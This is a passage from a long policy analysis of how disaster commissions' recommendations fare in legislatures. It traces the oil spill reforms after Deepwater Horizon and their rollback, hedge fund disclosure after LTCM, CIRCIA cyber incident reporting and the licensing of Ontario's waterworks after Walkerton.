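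Other business can take up the time a bill needs, or be attached to the bill and make it harder to pass. Reid's spill bill was what remained of a much larger energy and climate package. He dropped the climate provisions on 22 July and introduced the smaller bill on 28 July, shortly before the August recess, according to EESI, a Washington policy institute. The bill still contained incentives for natural gas and electric vehicles, and Republicans worried that Democrats would attach climate measures to it after the November elections. A senator who wanted safer drilling therefore had to take a position on other issues too.

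Urgency can also fade once an agency or the industry has acted. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations said in a Reuters story, carried by Insurance Journal, that the Senate bill's chances depended on how angry voters were. By then engineers had stopped the leak, and Interior had been reorganising its regulator since May. When the commissioners reported the following January, the energy committee's chairman, Jeff Bingaman, still insisted that legislation was necessary, as *Senate Hearing 112-1* shows. The evidence that Interior's work lost the bills any votes is circumstantial, since the bills' best-known opponents argued about cost and haste and did not claim that the problem was solved.

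### The arithmetic of five steps

Suppose a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then both chambers must agree on a single text. If it has a 70% chance at each of these five steps, independent of the others, its chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a unanimous commission raised the chance at one step to 90%, the overall chance would rise only to about 22%.

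In practice, the steps are not independent, because the same party leaders often influence the committee, the floor schedule and the negotiations with the other chamber. Suppose half of all bills have the leaders' support and a 95% chance at each step, while the other half have a 45% chance at each step. The average chance at a single step is still 70%, but about 40% of bills get through all five steps, and nearly all of those have the leaders' support. In that case, a commission would do better to win over the leaders than to lobby each committee in turn.

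A change that wins votes at one step in the legislature may also lose them at another. The Senate environment committee approved Menendez's bill only after amending it to abolish the liability cap, as Snow reported in *Senate panel removes spill liability cap passes Menendez bill*. The amendment probably made it harder to win over Democrats such as Landrieu and Mark Begich of Alaska, who wanted companies to pay more but also wanted smaller drillers to stay in business.

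### What Congress did enact

Obama signed three laws with oil spill provisions in 2010. Two provided money for the immediate response. The third, a Coast Guard authorisation act, made more lasting changes, mostly to the rules for ships. The House had first passed it six months before the spill.

The commission disbanded in 2011, but its members formed a group called Oil Spill Commission Action and began publishing report cards. In April 2012 they gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D. Their *Assessing Progress* (2013) raised Congress to a D+ for carrying out one recommendation, but said neither chamber had shown any interest in the many other outstanding issues.

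That one recommendation became the RESTORE Act of June 2012, which directs 80% of the Clean Water Act fines from the spill to ecosystem restoration and economic development in the Gulf. The bill had stalled in the House that spring, but unlike the drilling safety bills, it had the advantage of putting no new duty on oil companies and promising billions of dollars to states with influential members in both parties. Congress also allowed broader uses of the money than the commission had recommended. The commissioners had wanted it spent on ecosystems and worried that states would use it for other things.

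The liability cap is an example of what happened to the other recommendations. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited what a company owed for damage from an offshore spill to $75 million. The cap does not apply to clean-up costs, or to companies that were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP waived the cap and set aside $20 billion for claims. The commissioners pointed out that a smaller company might have gone bankrupt instead and left its victims unpaid.

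Congress has not changed the cap. The 1990 act requires adjustments for inflation, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of the old regulator's successors, made the first in a rule that raised the limit to $133.65 million in January 2015 (BOEM, 2014). A later rule raised it to about $167.8 million (BOEM, 2023). In real terms, a company's maximum liability is still roughly what Congress chose in 1990, and it is less than 2% of the $10 billion Menendez proposed.

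### What Interior and the industry did without Congress

The Interior Department moved much faster than Congress. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the Minerals Management Service broken up, and by the end of 2011 three bodies had replaced it. One handled leasing, one collected revenue, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (2026) credits the commission with this separation, but Interior had announced it eight months before the commission reported.

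In September 2010, Interior required companies to run a documented system for managing safety. The old regulator had tried to impose this requirement under several administrations, but the industry had resisted, even though many of the same companies worked under similar systems in the North Sea. Interior made an emergency drilling safety rule permanent in 2012. In 2016 it issued a broad rule on blowout preventers and well control, along with special requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

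The industry acted too. No system for capping a deepwater well was ready in 2010, and by 2013 three were available to every company in the Gulf. Oil companies also set up a Center for Offshore Safety. The commissioners had wanted such a body to be separate from any lobby group, but the companies housed it within the American Petroleum Institute. A former commissioner complained about this in NRDC's *Spill Commissioners Grade America's Ability to Prevent Another Oil Spill*.

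By 2013 the former commissioners judged that drilling had become much safer. They were assessing the effects of their own advice, but they had also given poor grades, so their praise deserves some weight.

Administrative action made legislation somewhat less necessary. It also brought the industry closer to paying for its own regulation, since fees and reimbursements covered about two-thirds of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's costs by 2013. But Interior had not adopted the safety case, and its secretary could not raise the liability cap by more than inflation or give the safety director a fixed statutory term. The commissioners had also warned that splitting the old regulator into bureaus under the same secretary would not fully protect safety officials from pressure to increase production.

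### Undoing the reforms

Donald Boesch, one of the commissioners, predicted the main weakness of this approach in April 2012. He said in Schrope's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* that a later administration could easily relax or withdraw the new requirements unless Congress wrote them into law.

The well control rule has since changed with each change of party in the White House. President Trump ordered a review in 2017, and Interior loosened the rule in 2019. The Biden administration revised it again in 2023. In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed loosening it again, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). An agency can also weaken a rule without rewriting it. Before the 2019 revision took effect, journalists reported that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers.

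The 2026 proposal is fairly modest. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start analysing why a blowout preventer failed. They would also keep the qualifications of their independent inspectors on file instead of sending them to the regulator. BSEE (2026) told tribal nations that the change would not affect the equipment's performance requirements or make drilling less safe. Still, regulators rely on failure reports to learn about defects before they cause a disaster, so a 30-day delay carries some risk.

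In August 2026, Interior proposed larger changes to the Arctic rule, its second attempt under Trump to weaken the rule (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The proposal would revise the requirements for relief rigs and containment equipment and stop requiring a separate operations plan, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. Interior says the changes would give companies flexibility while preserving safeguards.

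Financial rules have been just as unstable. A 2024 rule would have made offshore companies set aside about $6.9 billion more for dismantling their wells and platforms. Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations* reports that Interior never fully implemented the rule and proposed a weaker version in March 2026. Smaller companies would have borne about $6 billion of the total, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026), and their trade association welcomed the weaker proposal. Murkowski and Inhofe made a similar argument on behalf of small drillers in 2010.

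The reorganisation was the easiest reform to reverse. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that having two bureaus duplicated management, and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than the old regulator's structure. The commissioners had blamed both, finding that combining the duties had weakened the regulator and made it more open to outside pressure. Burgum did, however, keep revenue collection separate and leave the existing safety regulations in force.

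Former investigators warned that merging the Interior Department's offshore energy agencies could harm safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to examine the merger. Other members of Congress had been supportive or indifferent, and some seemed not to have heard of the plan (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*).

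A statute would probably have prevented this merger. S. 3516, which the Senate energy committee approved unanimously in 2010, would have established two bureaus in law, according to LegiScan's *US SB3516* (2010). Burgum would then have needed an act of Congress to merge them, not just his signature. The Senate's sixty-vote threshold, which helped to block reform in 2010, would have made such an act harder to pass in 2026.

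How easily an administration can undo a reform depends on how the reform was made. A single order reversed a reorganisation, but changing a rule takes a new rulemaking. The first Trump administration needed two years to loosen the well control rule, and much of it has survived.

Interior still had good reason to act before Congress did. There is little sign that waiting would have produced a law, and companies spent years drilling under stricter rules than they would otherwise have faced. Interior followed the commission's advice to act first and seek a statute afterwards, and it kept asking Congress for one.

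### Why Congress did not act

Lobbying is the most popular explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) reported that Murkowski had received $1.2 million from energy and natural resource interests over her career. But Alaska depends heavily on oil, and she might well have taken the same position without the donations. Companies in the industry also had different interests in the cap. Inhofe said the biggest companies would love a $10 billion limit because it would shut out their smaller competitors.

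The stronger evidence of industry influence comes from rulemaking before the spill. The old regulator proposed requiring companies to report more data on offshore incidents, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with the industry's complaints about the cost. Companies stopped even this reporting requirement without Congress being involved.

Party control explains a good deal of what happened after 2010. The House passed a strong drilling safety bill under Democrats and did not act on the commission's safety recommendations under Republicans, and Interior has tightened and loosened its rules as the presidency changed parties. Party control explains much less about the summer of 2010, when Democrats held both chambers and the White House. Two of the senators who had doubts about removing the cap were Democrats from oil states.

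The design of the institution best explains what happened to the reorganisation. Members of both parties had approved S. 3516 in committee, so opposition to its main idea can't have been the obstacle. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 28 July 2010, the day Reid introduced his much more contentious energy bill, and it never got a vote. The next year's version failed in a dispute over revenue sharing, a demand that Landrieu and Murkowski had attached themselves. In April 2012 the two senators said that a majority of the Senate would gladly pass a safety bill, and they blamed a small number of colleagues who refused to debate revenue sharing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*.

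Some legislators also had a reasoned objection, at least on the liability cap. The commissioners accepted both that a company should not leave others to pay for billions of dollars of damage it caused, and that a small company that drills safely and can pay for a spill should not have to leave the market. They suggested phasing in a higher limit or letting companies insure one another through a common pool. Begich drafted a similar plan in August 2010, under which each company would carry at least $250 million of insurance and all offshore producers would share the liability above that, up to $20 billion. He said most people agreed that the existing $75 million limit was too low. Honest disagreement about small drillers can explain why senators rejected unlimited liability, but not why Congress kept a figure that hardly anyone defended. Senators never had to vote on a compromise, and without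 new legislation the 1990 limit stayed in force.

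## Mandatory disclosure and incident reporting: why they pass, and why they pass late

Congress enacted none of the oil spill commission's proposals on drilling safety, not even the one for published reports of accidents and near misses. In other fields, legislators have often required disclosure when they would not require a licence, though it has usually taken them years.

Disclosure costs the state less than licensing because the company does most of the work. To license the pesticide plant in the earlier example, a government needs engineers to examine the design, inspectors to revisit the plant, and an official who signs the permit and takes the blame if the plant leaks. To require a yearly list of chemicals, it needs a form, a place to publish the list, and staff to look for false entries.

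Legislators can also pass a disclosure law without agreeing on how safe is safe enough. Members who think a plant is dangerous and members who think it is harmless can both vote to tell the neighbours what it stores. The government doesn't tell the company how to run its business, and leaves the response to neighbours, insurers and investors. But if they ignore the information or can't act on it, the plant remains as dangerous as before.

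### The Securities Act of 1933

Congress faced this choice after the stock market crash of 1929. Many states already had "blue sky" laws, beginning with Kansas in 1911, and some let an official forbid a company to sell shares he considered unsound. Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote an early draft of the federal bill that would have let the commission revoke a company's registration if the business did not rest on sound principles. Sam Rayburn, who chaired the House committee, brought in other lawyers to redraft the bill, and they removed that power.

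Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company selling shares to the public must file a statement about its business, finances and managers, and give investors a prospectus. Officials can stop the sale if the statement is false or leaves out something important, but not because the shares are a bad buy. A company that planned to extract gold from seawater could sell shares as long as it disclosed that nobody had ever made money that way. The act also makes it illegal to tell a buyer that the government has approved an investment. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Congress for this approach, saying that the government should do nothing that might look like a guarantee.

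The act calls the filing "registration", but it mainly requires disclosure. Investors could enforce it by suing directors and underwriters over misleading statements. The act passed three and a half years after the crash, under a new president and a new Congress.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The 1933 act covers sales to the public. Hedge funds are private investment pools that avoid most of its requirements by selling only to wealthy people and institutions. For decades few people minded, because rich investors could look after themselves and their losses hurt nobody else.

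Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut fund founded in 1994, changed that. It mainly bet that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. The gains on each bet were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make them worthwhile. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. By the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets on capital of $2.3 billion, a ratio of over 50 to 1, so a 2% fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out the capital. It also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion.

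Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts on 17 August 1998. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, and prices that LTCM had expected to converge moved apart. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. By late September it was days from default. The firms that had lent to it or traded with it feared that if they all sold its positions at once, prices would collapse and hurt companies that had never dealt with the fund. On 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal, but put in no money.

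The treasury secretary asked the President's Working Group, an interagency body rather than a commission, to study what had happened. Its members headed the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so they could carry out some of their own advice. They reported in April 1999, seven months after the rescue.

The group blamed excessive borrowing, and the banks and brokers that had allowed it. It wanted hedge funds to publish financial information more often, including measures of how much they stood to lose. Funds that traded futures already filed yearly reports with the CFTC, and the group wanted the larger funds to file every quarter. Congress would have to pass a law to cover other funds, and the group said that law should serve only to promote public disclosure. The group also wanted public companies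 to disclose how much they had at stake in heavily indebted financial firms.

The group considered regulating hedge funds directly and acknowledged that capital requirements might limit borrowing more effectively. It did not recommend them, because some funds might move offshore and the rules would be costly and hard to apply. It left the option open in case disclosure and better bank supervision failed.

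### The disclosure bills of 1999

In September 1999 Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Hedge Fund Disclosure Act with bipartisan support. CNNMoney's *House eyes fund rules* (1999) reported that the original bill covered funds with more than $3 billion of capital or $20 billion of assets. An amendment lowered those limits to $1 billion and $3 billion, at which the bill would have covered about 25 of some 3,000 hedge funds. Each would have reported quarterly to the Federal Reserve, which would have published the reports. Baker said the bill would provide information, not regulation.

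Even this drew objections at a March 2000 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *H.R. 2924—The Hedge Fund Disclosure Act* (2000). Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the bill a solution in search of a problem and said lenders had already overhauled their checks on hedge funds. Donald Manzullo, an Illinois Republican, predicted that disclosure would lead to regulation and push funds abroad. Toomey asked how the Federal Reserve could read that a fund was taking excessive risks and then do nothing. Lewis Sachs, representing the Treasury and the Working Group, replied that nobody in the group wanted to go further and that the bill gave regulators no new power to intervene. When Judy Biggert, another Illinois Republican, asked what the disclosure was for, Sachs said it was for the market, which would charge reckless funds more to borrow.

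Some members worried instead that a fund filing reports with the Federal Reserve would appear to have government backing. That could create moral hazard, in which people take more risk because they expect somebody else to bear the loss. The Federal Reserve shared the worry, but only about confidential reports. Parkinson (2000), in *Hedge funds and over-the-counter derivatives*, told the House committee that an earlier version of the bill would have let officials collect confidential details of funds' positions. The Federal Reserve opposed this because lenders might assume regulators were supervising the funds and stop checking for themselves. It supported the bill once the sponsors removed the provision, though it still wanted the SEC to collect the reports.

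The bill was narrow and had cosponsors from both parties and the support of every agency in the Working Group, but ProPublica's *H.R.2924* lists no major action after 16 March 2000, the day of the hearing. A rival bill from Representative Edward Markey and Senator Byron Dorgan died too. It would also have given securities regulators new powers over unsupervised derivatives dealers, according to American Banker's *Bill Would Impose Tighter Regulation on Hedge Funds*. *The Regulation of Hedge Funds* (Edwards 2003) concluded that hedge funds faced no new regulation once the political excitement over LTCM had passed.

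Paul Kanjorski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had warned of this at the hearing. Eighteen months after the rescue, he expected the lesson and the pressure for a law to fade. Lenders had tightened their terms, which let opponents argue that the market had fixed the problem. But as early as April 1999, the Working Group had noticed banks starting to relax those terms. LTCM also lacked the conditions that Balleisen found behind significant reform, because the disaster never fully happened and the clearest victims were the fund's rich owners.

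### The SEC's registration rule

Hedge funds kept growing, and the SEC tried to act without Congress, as the Interior Department later did on offshore drilling. On 26 October 2004, its commissioners voted 3–2 to make most hedge fund managers register as investment advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hedge Funds*. Managers would have to disclose basic information and let inspectors examine their books. The SEC mainly wanted to catch fraud, and it said it did not want to restrict how funds invested or borrowed. The rule would therefore not have produced the public reports on risk that the Working Group wanted.

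The SEC had weak legal authority for its rule. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempted advisers with fewer than fifteen clients from registration, and advisers normally counted each fund as one client. An adviser running ten funds with ninety investors each had ten clients and was exempt. The SEC's rule counted each fund's investors instead, so the same adviser would have had 900 clients.

Phillip Goldstein, a fund manager, sued over the SEC's rule requiring hedge fund managers to register. In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Goldstein, Phillip, et al v. SEC* (2006). The judges called the rule arbitrary and said that the SEC's reading of the word "client" came close to violating the statute's plain language, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Requiring Hedge Fund Managers to Register* (2006). By then the rule had been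 in effect for less than five months, and almost 1,000 hedge funds had registered, according to estimates in Euromoney's *Court gives short shrift to SEC hedge fund ruling* (2006).

The SEC decided in August not to ask the full court to rehear the case, as Davis Polk's *Investment Management Regulatory Update* (2006) reported. Baker had started to revive his old bill in July, according to Institutional Investor's *Baker Cooking Up A New Old Hedge Fund Bill* (2006), but the effort failed. In February 2007 the Working Group, which had asked Congress for a disclosure law eight years earlier, issued new private-fund principles that relied on market discipline and did not call for legislation.

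### What Congress enacted in 2010

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led Congress to act where the LTCM rescue had not, even though the Congressional Research Service found that few people saw hedge funds as a main cause of the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the fifteen-client exemption and required most managers of large private funds to register with the SEC and report on their funds. The reporting provision passed as a small part of a very large bill, nearly twelve years after the LTCM rescue.

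It was also a different measure from the one the Working Group had recommended.

| | Working Group, 1999 | Baker bill as amended, 2000 | SEC rule, 2004 | Dodd-Frank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Larger hedge funds | About 25 of the largest hedge funds | Most hedge fund managers | Managers with $150 million or more in private funds |
| Main duty | Quarterly financial and risk reports | Quarterly financial and risk reports | Registration and inspection | Registration, inspection and detailed reports |
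| Who sees the reports | The public | The public | Mainly the SEC | Regulators, in confidence |
| Result | Request to Congress | Died in the House | Struck down in 2006 | In force |

Dodd-Frank reached far more managers than Baker's bill would have, but the public does not see what they file on Form PF, which the SEC and CFTC created under the act. The Federal Reserve had opposed a similar arrangement in 2000. To prevent another LTCM, the Working Group wanted lenders and investors to have the facts and act on them, whereas Congress, in Dodd-Frank, wanted regulators to spot dangers to the financial system. Ken Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, had told Sachs in 2000 that he thought the point all along was to inform regulators.

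The 1999 recommendation was at best partly implemented, because its main element was publication and the reports were kept confidential. Confidentiality probably made the reporting duty easier to pass, since it addressed the industry's main complaint, which was about trade secrets.

Form PF is still in use, but the plan to expand it has stalled. In February 2024 the SEC and CFTC adopted amendments requiring more detail, with a compliance date of March 2025. They have since postponed that date four times, most recently to 1 July 2027 in their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). The agencies acknowledge that regulators will not have the new information if markets come under severe stress before then. When they announced the third delay in 2025, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw accused her colleagues of postponing the amendments so they could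 undo them before they took effect, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*.

In April 2026 the agencies proposed to shrink the form. Managers would have to file only if they had $1 billion in private funds, up from $150 million. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026) gives the SEC's estimate that this would exempt about half of the filers while covering over 90% of private fund assets. The threshold for the extra duties on large hedge fund managers would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, according to Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*. If the purpose is to find the next LTCM, a higher filing threshold is easy to defend, and the 1999 bill was aimed at far fewer funds. Asking large funds fewer questions is harder to justify on that ground.

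### The Solarium Commission and the cyber reporting act

Congress moved faster on cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an agenda commission that Congress created in 2018, recommended in March 2020 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the federal government. Most private companies had no such duty, so officials often learned about an attack only if the victim chose to tell them. Four of the commission's members were serving in Congress, and it published draft bills with its recommendations, two advantages that the oil spill commission lacked.

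Several intrusions then strengthened the case for mandatory reporting. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had broken into its systems. Its investigation found that they had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government, and if it had kept quiet, the campaign might have run for months longer. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to get into tens of thousands of servers. That May a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. The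 company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Even so, an attempt to add a reporting duty to the annual defence bill failed in December 2021 after a late dispute over who would have to report ransom payments. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and American officials warned of retaliatory cyberattacks. Congress put the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) into a government spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, almost exactly two years after the commission reported. As with the Hart-Rudman Commission, the proposal was ready before the events that led Congress to pass it.

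CIRCIA gives a company 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is meant to warn other likely targets and look for patterns. But the duties start only when CISA's rule takes effect, and the act left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the rule would cover.

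CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. It then aimed for May 2026 and planned public meetings for March and April, but had to postpone the meetings because funding for its parent department lapsed, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reported. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people took part in the meetings, which were held in June. CISA also missed a September target for the final rule.

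CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. No company has had to file a report under the act, more than four and a half years after Biden signed it.

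### Why it took years to define an incident

Disclosure may not need an agreed standard of safety, but incident reporting needs an agreed threshold for what must be reported. Setting one is fairly easy for chemical accidents, because deaths and the cost of damage are measurable. It is harder for computer network intrusions, which may leave no visible damage and go unnoticed by the victim for months.

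CISA's draft covers "substantial" incidents, including a serious loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, a serious effect on safety, a major disruption of operations, and some break-ins through a supplier. A hospital might find on Monday that someone has used a stolen password to get into its appointment system. By Thursday it might know that the intruder read some patient records, but not how many, or whether he could have reached the medical equipment. Its lawyers would have to decide whether the loss was substantial and when the staff first had reason to believe it was, because the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from then.

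The SolarWinds attack shows why the reporting threshold matters. If installing the bad update had counted as an incident, CISA might have received 18,000 reports, nearly all from organisations the hackers then ignored. If only proven damage had counted, it might have received none until the hackers had finished. The act is meant to reveal attacks early, which is a reason to set a low threshold, but a low threshold also produces the most reports that go unread for lack of time.

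Deciding who must report was just as difficult. CISA estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA defined the sectors partly from government plans, many dating from 2015, that were not intended as legal definitions. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that a company could fall into several sectors at once.

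Many of these organisations already report to another agency. The draft covers about 72,000 defence contractors that must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Publicly traded companies must report important incidents to the SEC. CIRCIA lets a company skip the second report if CISA has a suitable agreement with the other agency, but the agencies have to negotiate those agreements. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies' main complaints included that CISA had not done enough to align the rules, that the draft covered too many companies, that it would probably produce a flood of minor reports, and that victims would have to hand over too much sensitive information.

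Some of the delay had more mundane causes, such as the funding lapse, but CISA had already missed the statutory deadline by then. It said it needed more time because of the volume of comments and because it wanted to simplify the rule. Congress agreed on CIRCIA partly because the law left these questions open, and the companies and officials who disagreed about them then had the same argument during the rulemaking.

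### Objections and how to design around them

The most common complaint about disclosure is that nobody reads it. At the 2000 hearing, Manzullo asked whether the trustees of an ordinary pension plan would really study a bank's statements about hedge funds. Baker replied that more information would make losses less likely. Sachs had conceded in his opening statement that people may not use the information they have, but added that they certainly cannot use what they lack. He was right, but the LTCM case offers only limited support for disclosure. Sachs said that some of the fund's lenders had the information they needed and failed to act on it, while others never got it or never asked for it. Parkinson doubted that quarterly reports would help lenders much, since a hedge fund can change its positions in days. He thought the reports would be more useful to policymakers and the public.

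Disclosure should be designed to give a particular reader usable information in time to act. A lender, for example, needs current figures on a borrower's total debts, and a network defender needs to know within days how an attacker got in. In its voluntary reporting form, which it updated in November 2026, CISA asks victims to describe an attack in the standard terms of a catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Analysts can then compare reports from a hospital and a power company and see whether the same group attacked both.

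Companies also say that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Toomey compared disclosure to making a biscuit company publish its recipe, since a hedge fund's strategy is all it has to sell. Baker's amended bill addressed this concern by barring regulators from demanding proprietary information, though Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat who supported the bill, wanted a clearer definition of the term.

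Another option is to ask for a summary. A fund might report its value at risk, for example that it expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Rivals would learn how much the fund could lose but not what it owned. A summary can mislead, though. LTCM's losses in 1998 far exceeded the likely losses calculated with its risk models, so its value at risk might have reassured lenders even though its ratio of debt to capital should have alarmed them. Dodd-Frank instead uses confidential filing, which lets regulators ask for much more detail but leaves lenders and the public unable to check whether the regulators have understood it.

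In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement had a reasonable purpose and was not unduly burdensome. Courts still disagree about how far this rule applies beyond advertising. Dodd-Frank also covered minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the SEC's rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be" conflict free. The D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015, partly because it made companies pass moral judgement on themselves. It left in place the duty to investigate and report on their supply chains. A legislature therefore takes less legal risk by requiring a company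 to report what happened, when and how much than by requiring it to label itself dangerous. Confidential reports to a regulator probably carry less risk than public statements, although the conflict minerals case shows that a requirement to file with an agency can still violate the First Amendment.

The hardest problem for incident reporting is that an honest report may help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it. The company's lawyers then have good reason to delay, to write as little as possible, or to decide that the incident was not substantial. CIRCIA therefore protects these reports. Nobody can sue a company for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court, and the public cannot get it through a freedom of information request. Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they have only because the company reported it to CISA.

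The protection does not cover the underlying facts. If a hospital left its systems unpatched for a year, patients can still sue and try to prove it from the hospital's own records. If a company fails to report an incident and CISA learns of it some other way, CISA can request information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what the subpoena produces to prosecutors or regulators. Lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend reporting when the company expects CISA to find out.

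## Licensing: when a legislature agrees to require permission

A licensing law, unlike a disclosure law, has to set a standard of safety, because an official must approve or reject each applicant. Governments have still accepted licensing proposals after some disasters. Ontario passed a new act that led to licences for municipal waterworks, and Britain used powers under an existing act to ban offshore platforms from operating without a regulator's approval. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London later proposed licensing the companies that build tower blocks. The British government accepted the proposal in February 2025 but had not introduced a bill for it by late 2026.

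### What a licensing law has to settle

A legislature that decides to license pesticide plants like the one in the earlier example first has to decide who needs the licence. If the company needs one, a single licence might cover five plants, including an old one with bad valves. If each plant needs one, officials will look at the bad valves, but the company has to apply five times. The law could also license the manager, but the manager might leave. A disclosure law has to draw similar lines, but mistakes do less harm. A firm that a disclosure law covers by accident fills in an unnecessary form, whereas under a licensing law it may have to stop work.

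The legislature also has to choose the test for granting a licence. The law could set a fixed limit, such as no more than ten tonnes of gas within a kilometre of houses. Officials can check a limit easily, but it may not suit some plants and may go out of date. The law could instead require the company to argue that its own plant is safe enough. That works better for unusual plants, as long as the officials know enough to find the flaws in the argument.

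Choosing who judges license applicants is difficult because the people who know an industry best often work in it or promote it. A new agency would be more independent but might take years to set up. Private auditors can do some of the checking, though the applicant usually pays them.

Existing plants are the hardest part of licensing politically. Exempting them, often called grandfathering, wins over their owners but leaves the oldest equipment unlicensed. Requiring a licence from the first day could close every plant in the country while officials review the applications. Legislatures can avoid both problems by setting a deadline for existing plants to qualify.

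Finally, a company that is refused a license needs to know why and be able to appeal. Mondaq's *The Week That Was* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a British tribunal ruled against the Building Safety Regulator in a case about a loft conversion and extension. A London council had refused the owner a certificate without adequately explaining why, and the regulator had rejected his appeal partly on grounds the council had never raised. The tribunal found this unfair and outside the regulator's powers.

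Officials will hesitate to withdraw a plant's licence if the plant is a town's main employer or the only supplier of something people need. They are more likely to act if the law also lets them impose smaller penalties or put somebody else in charge.

### Walkerton and the licensing of waterworks

In May 2000, E. coli contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill (Dale, 2002, *Part Two of Walkerton drinking water report released*). The main source was manure on a farm near one of the town's wells. An inquiry led by Dennis O'Connor, a senior Ontario judge, found several failures in how the province had overseen the town's water. His second report, in May 2002, covered drinking water across the province.

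The two reports made 121 recommendations, according to Kwofie, who wrote about them for the Canadian Environmental Law Association 25 years after the outbreak. In the second report, O'Connor asked for a Safe Drinking Water Act and for a licence that every owner of a municipal water system would need. The Ontario Ministry of the Environment listed the five things an owner would have to have:

- a certificate of approval for the facility
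- a permit to take water
- approved operational plans
- an approved financial plan
- an accredited operating authority, meaning the body that runs the system from day to day.

Ontario already required the certificate and the permit, so the licence combined existing permissions and added tests of how well the owner and operator managed the system.

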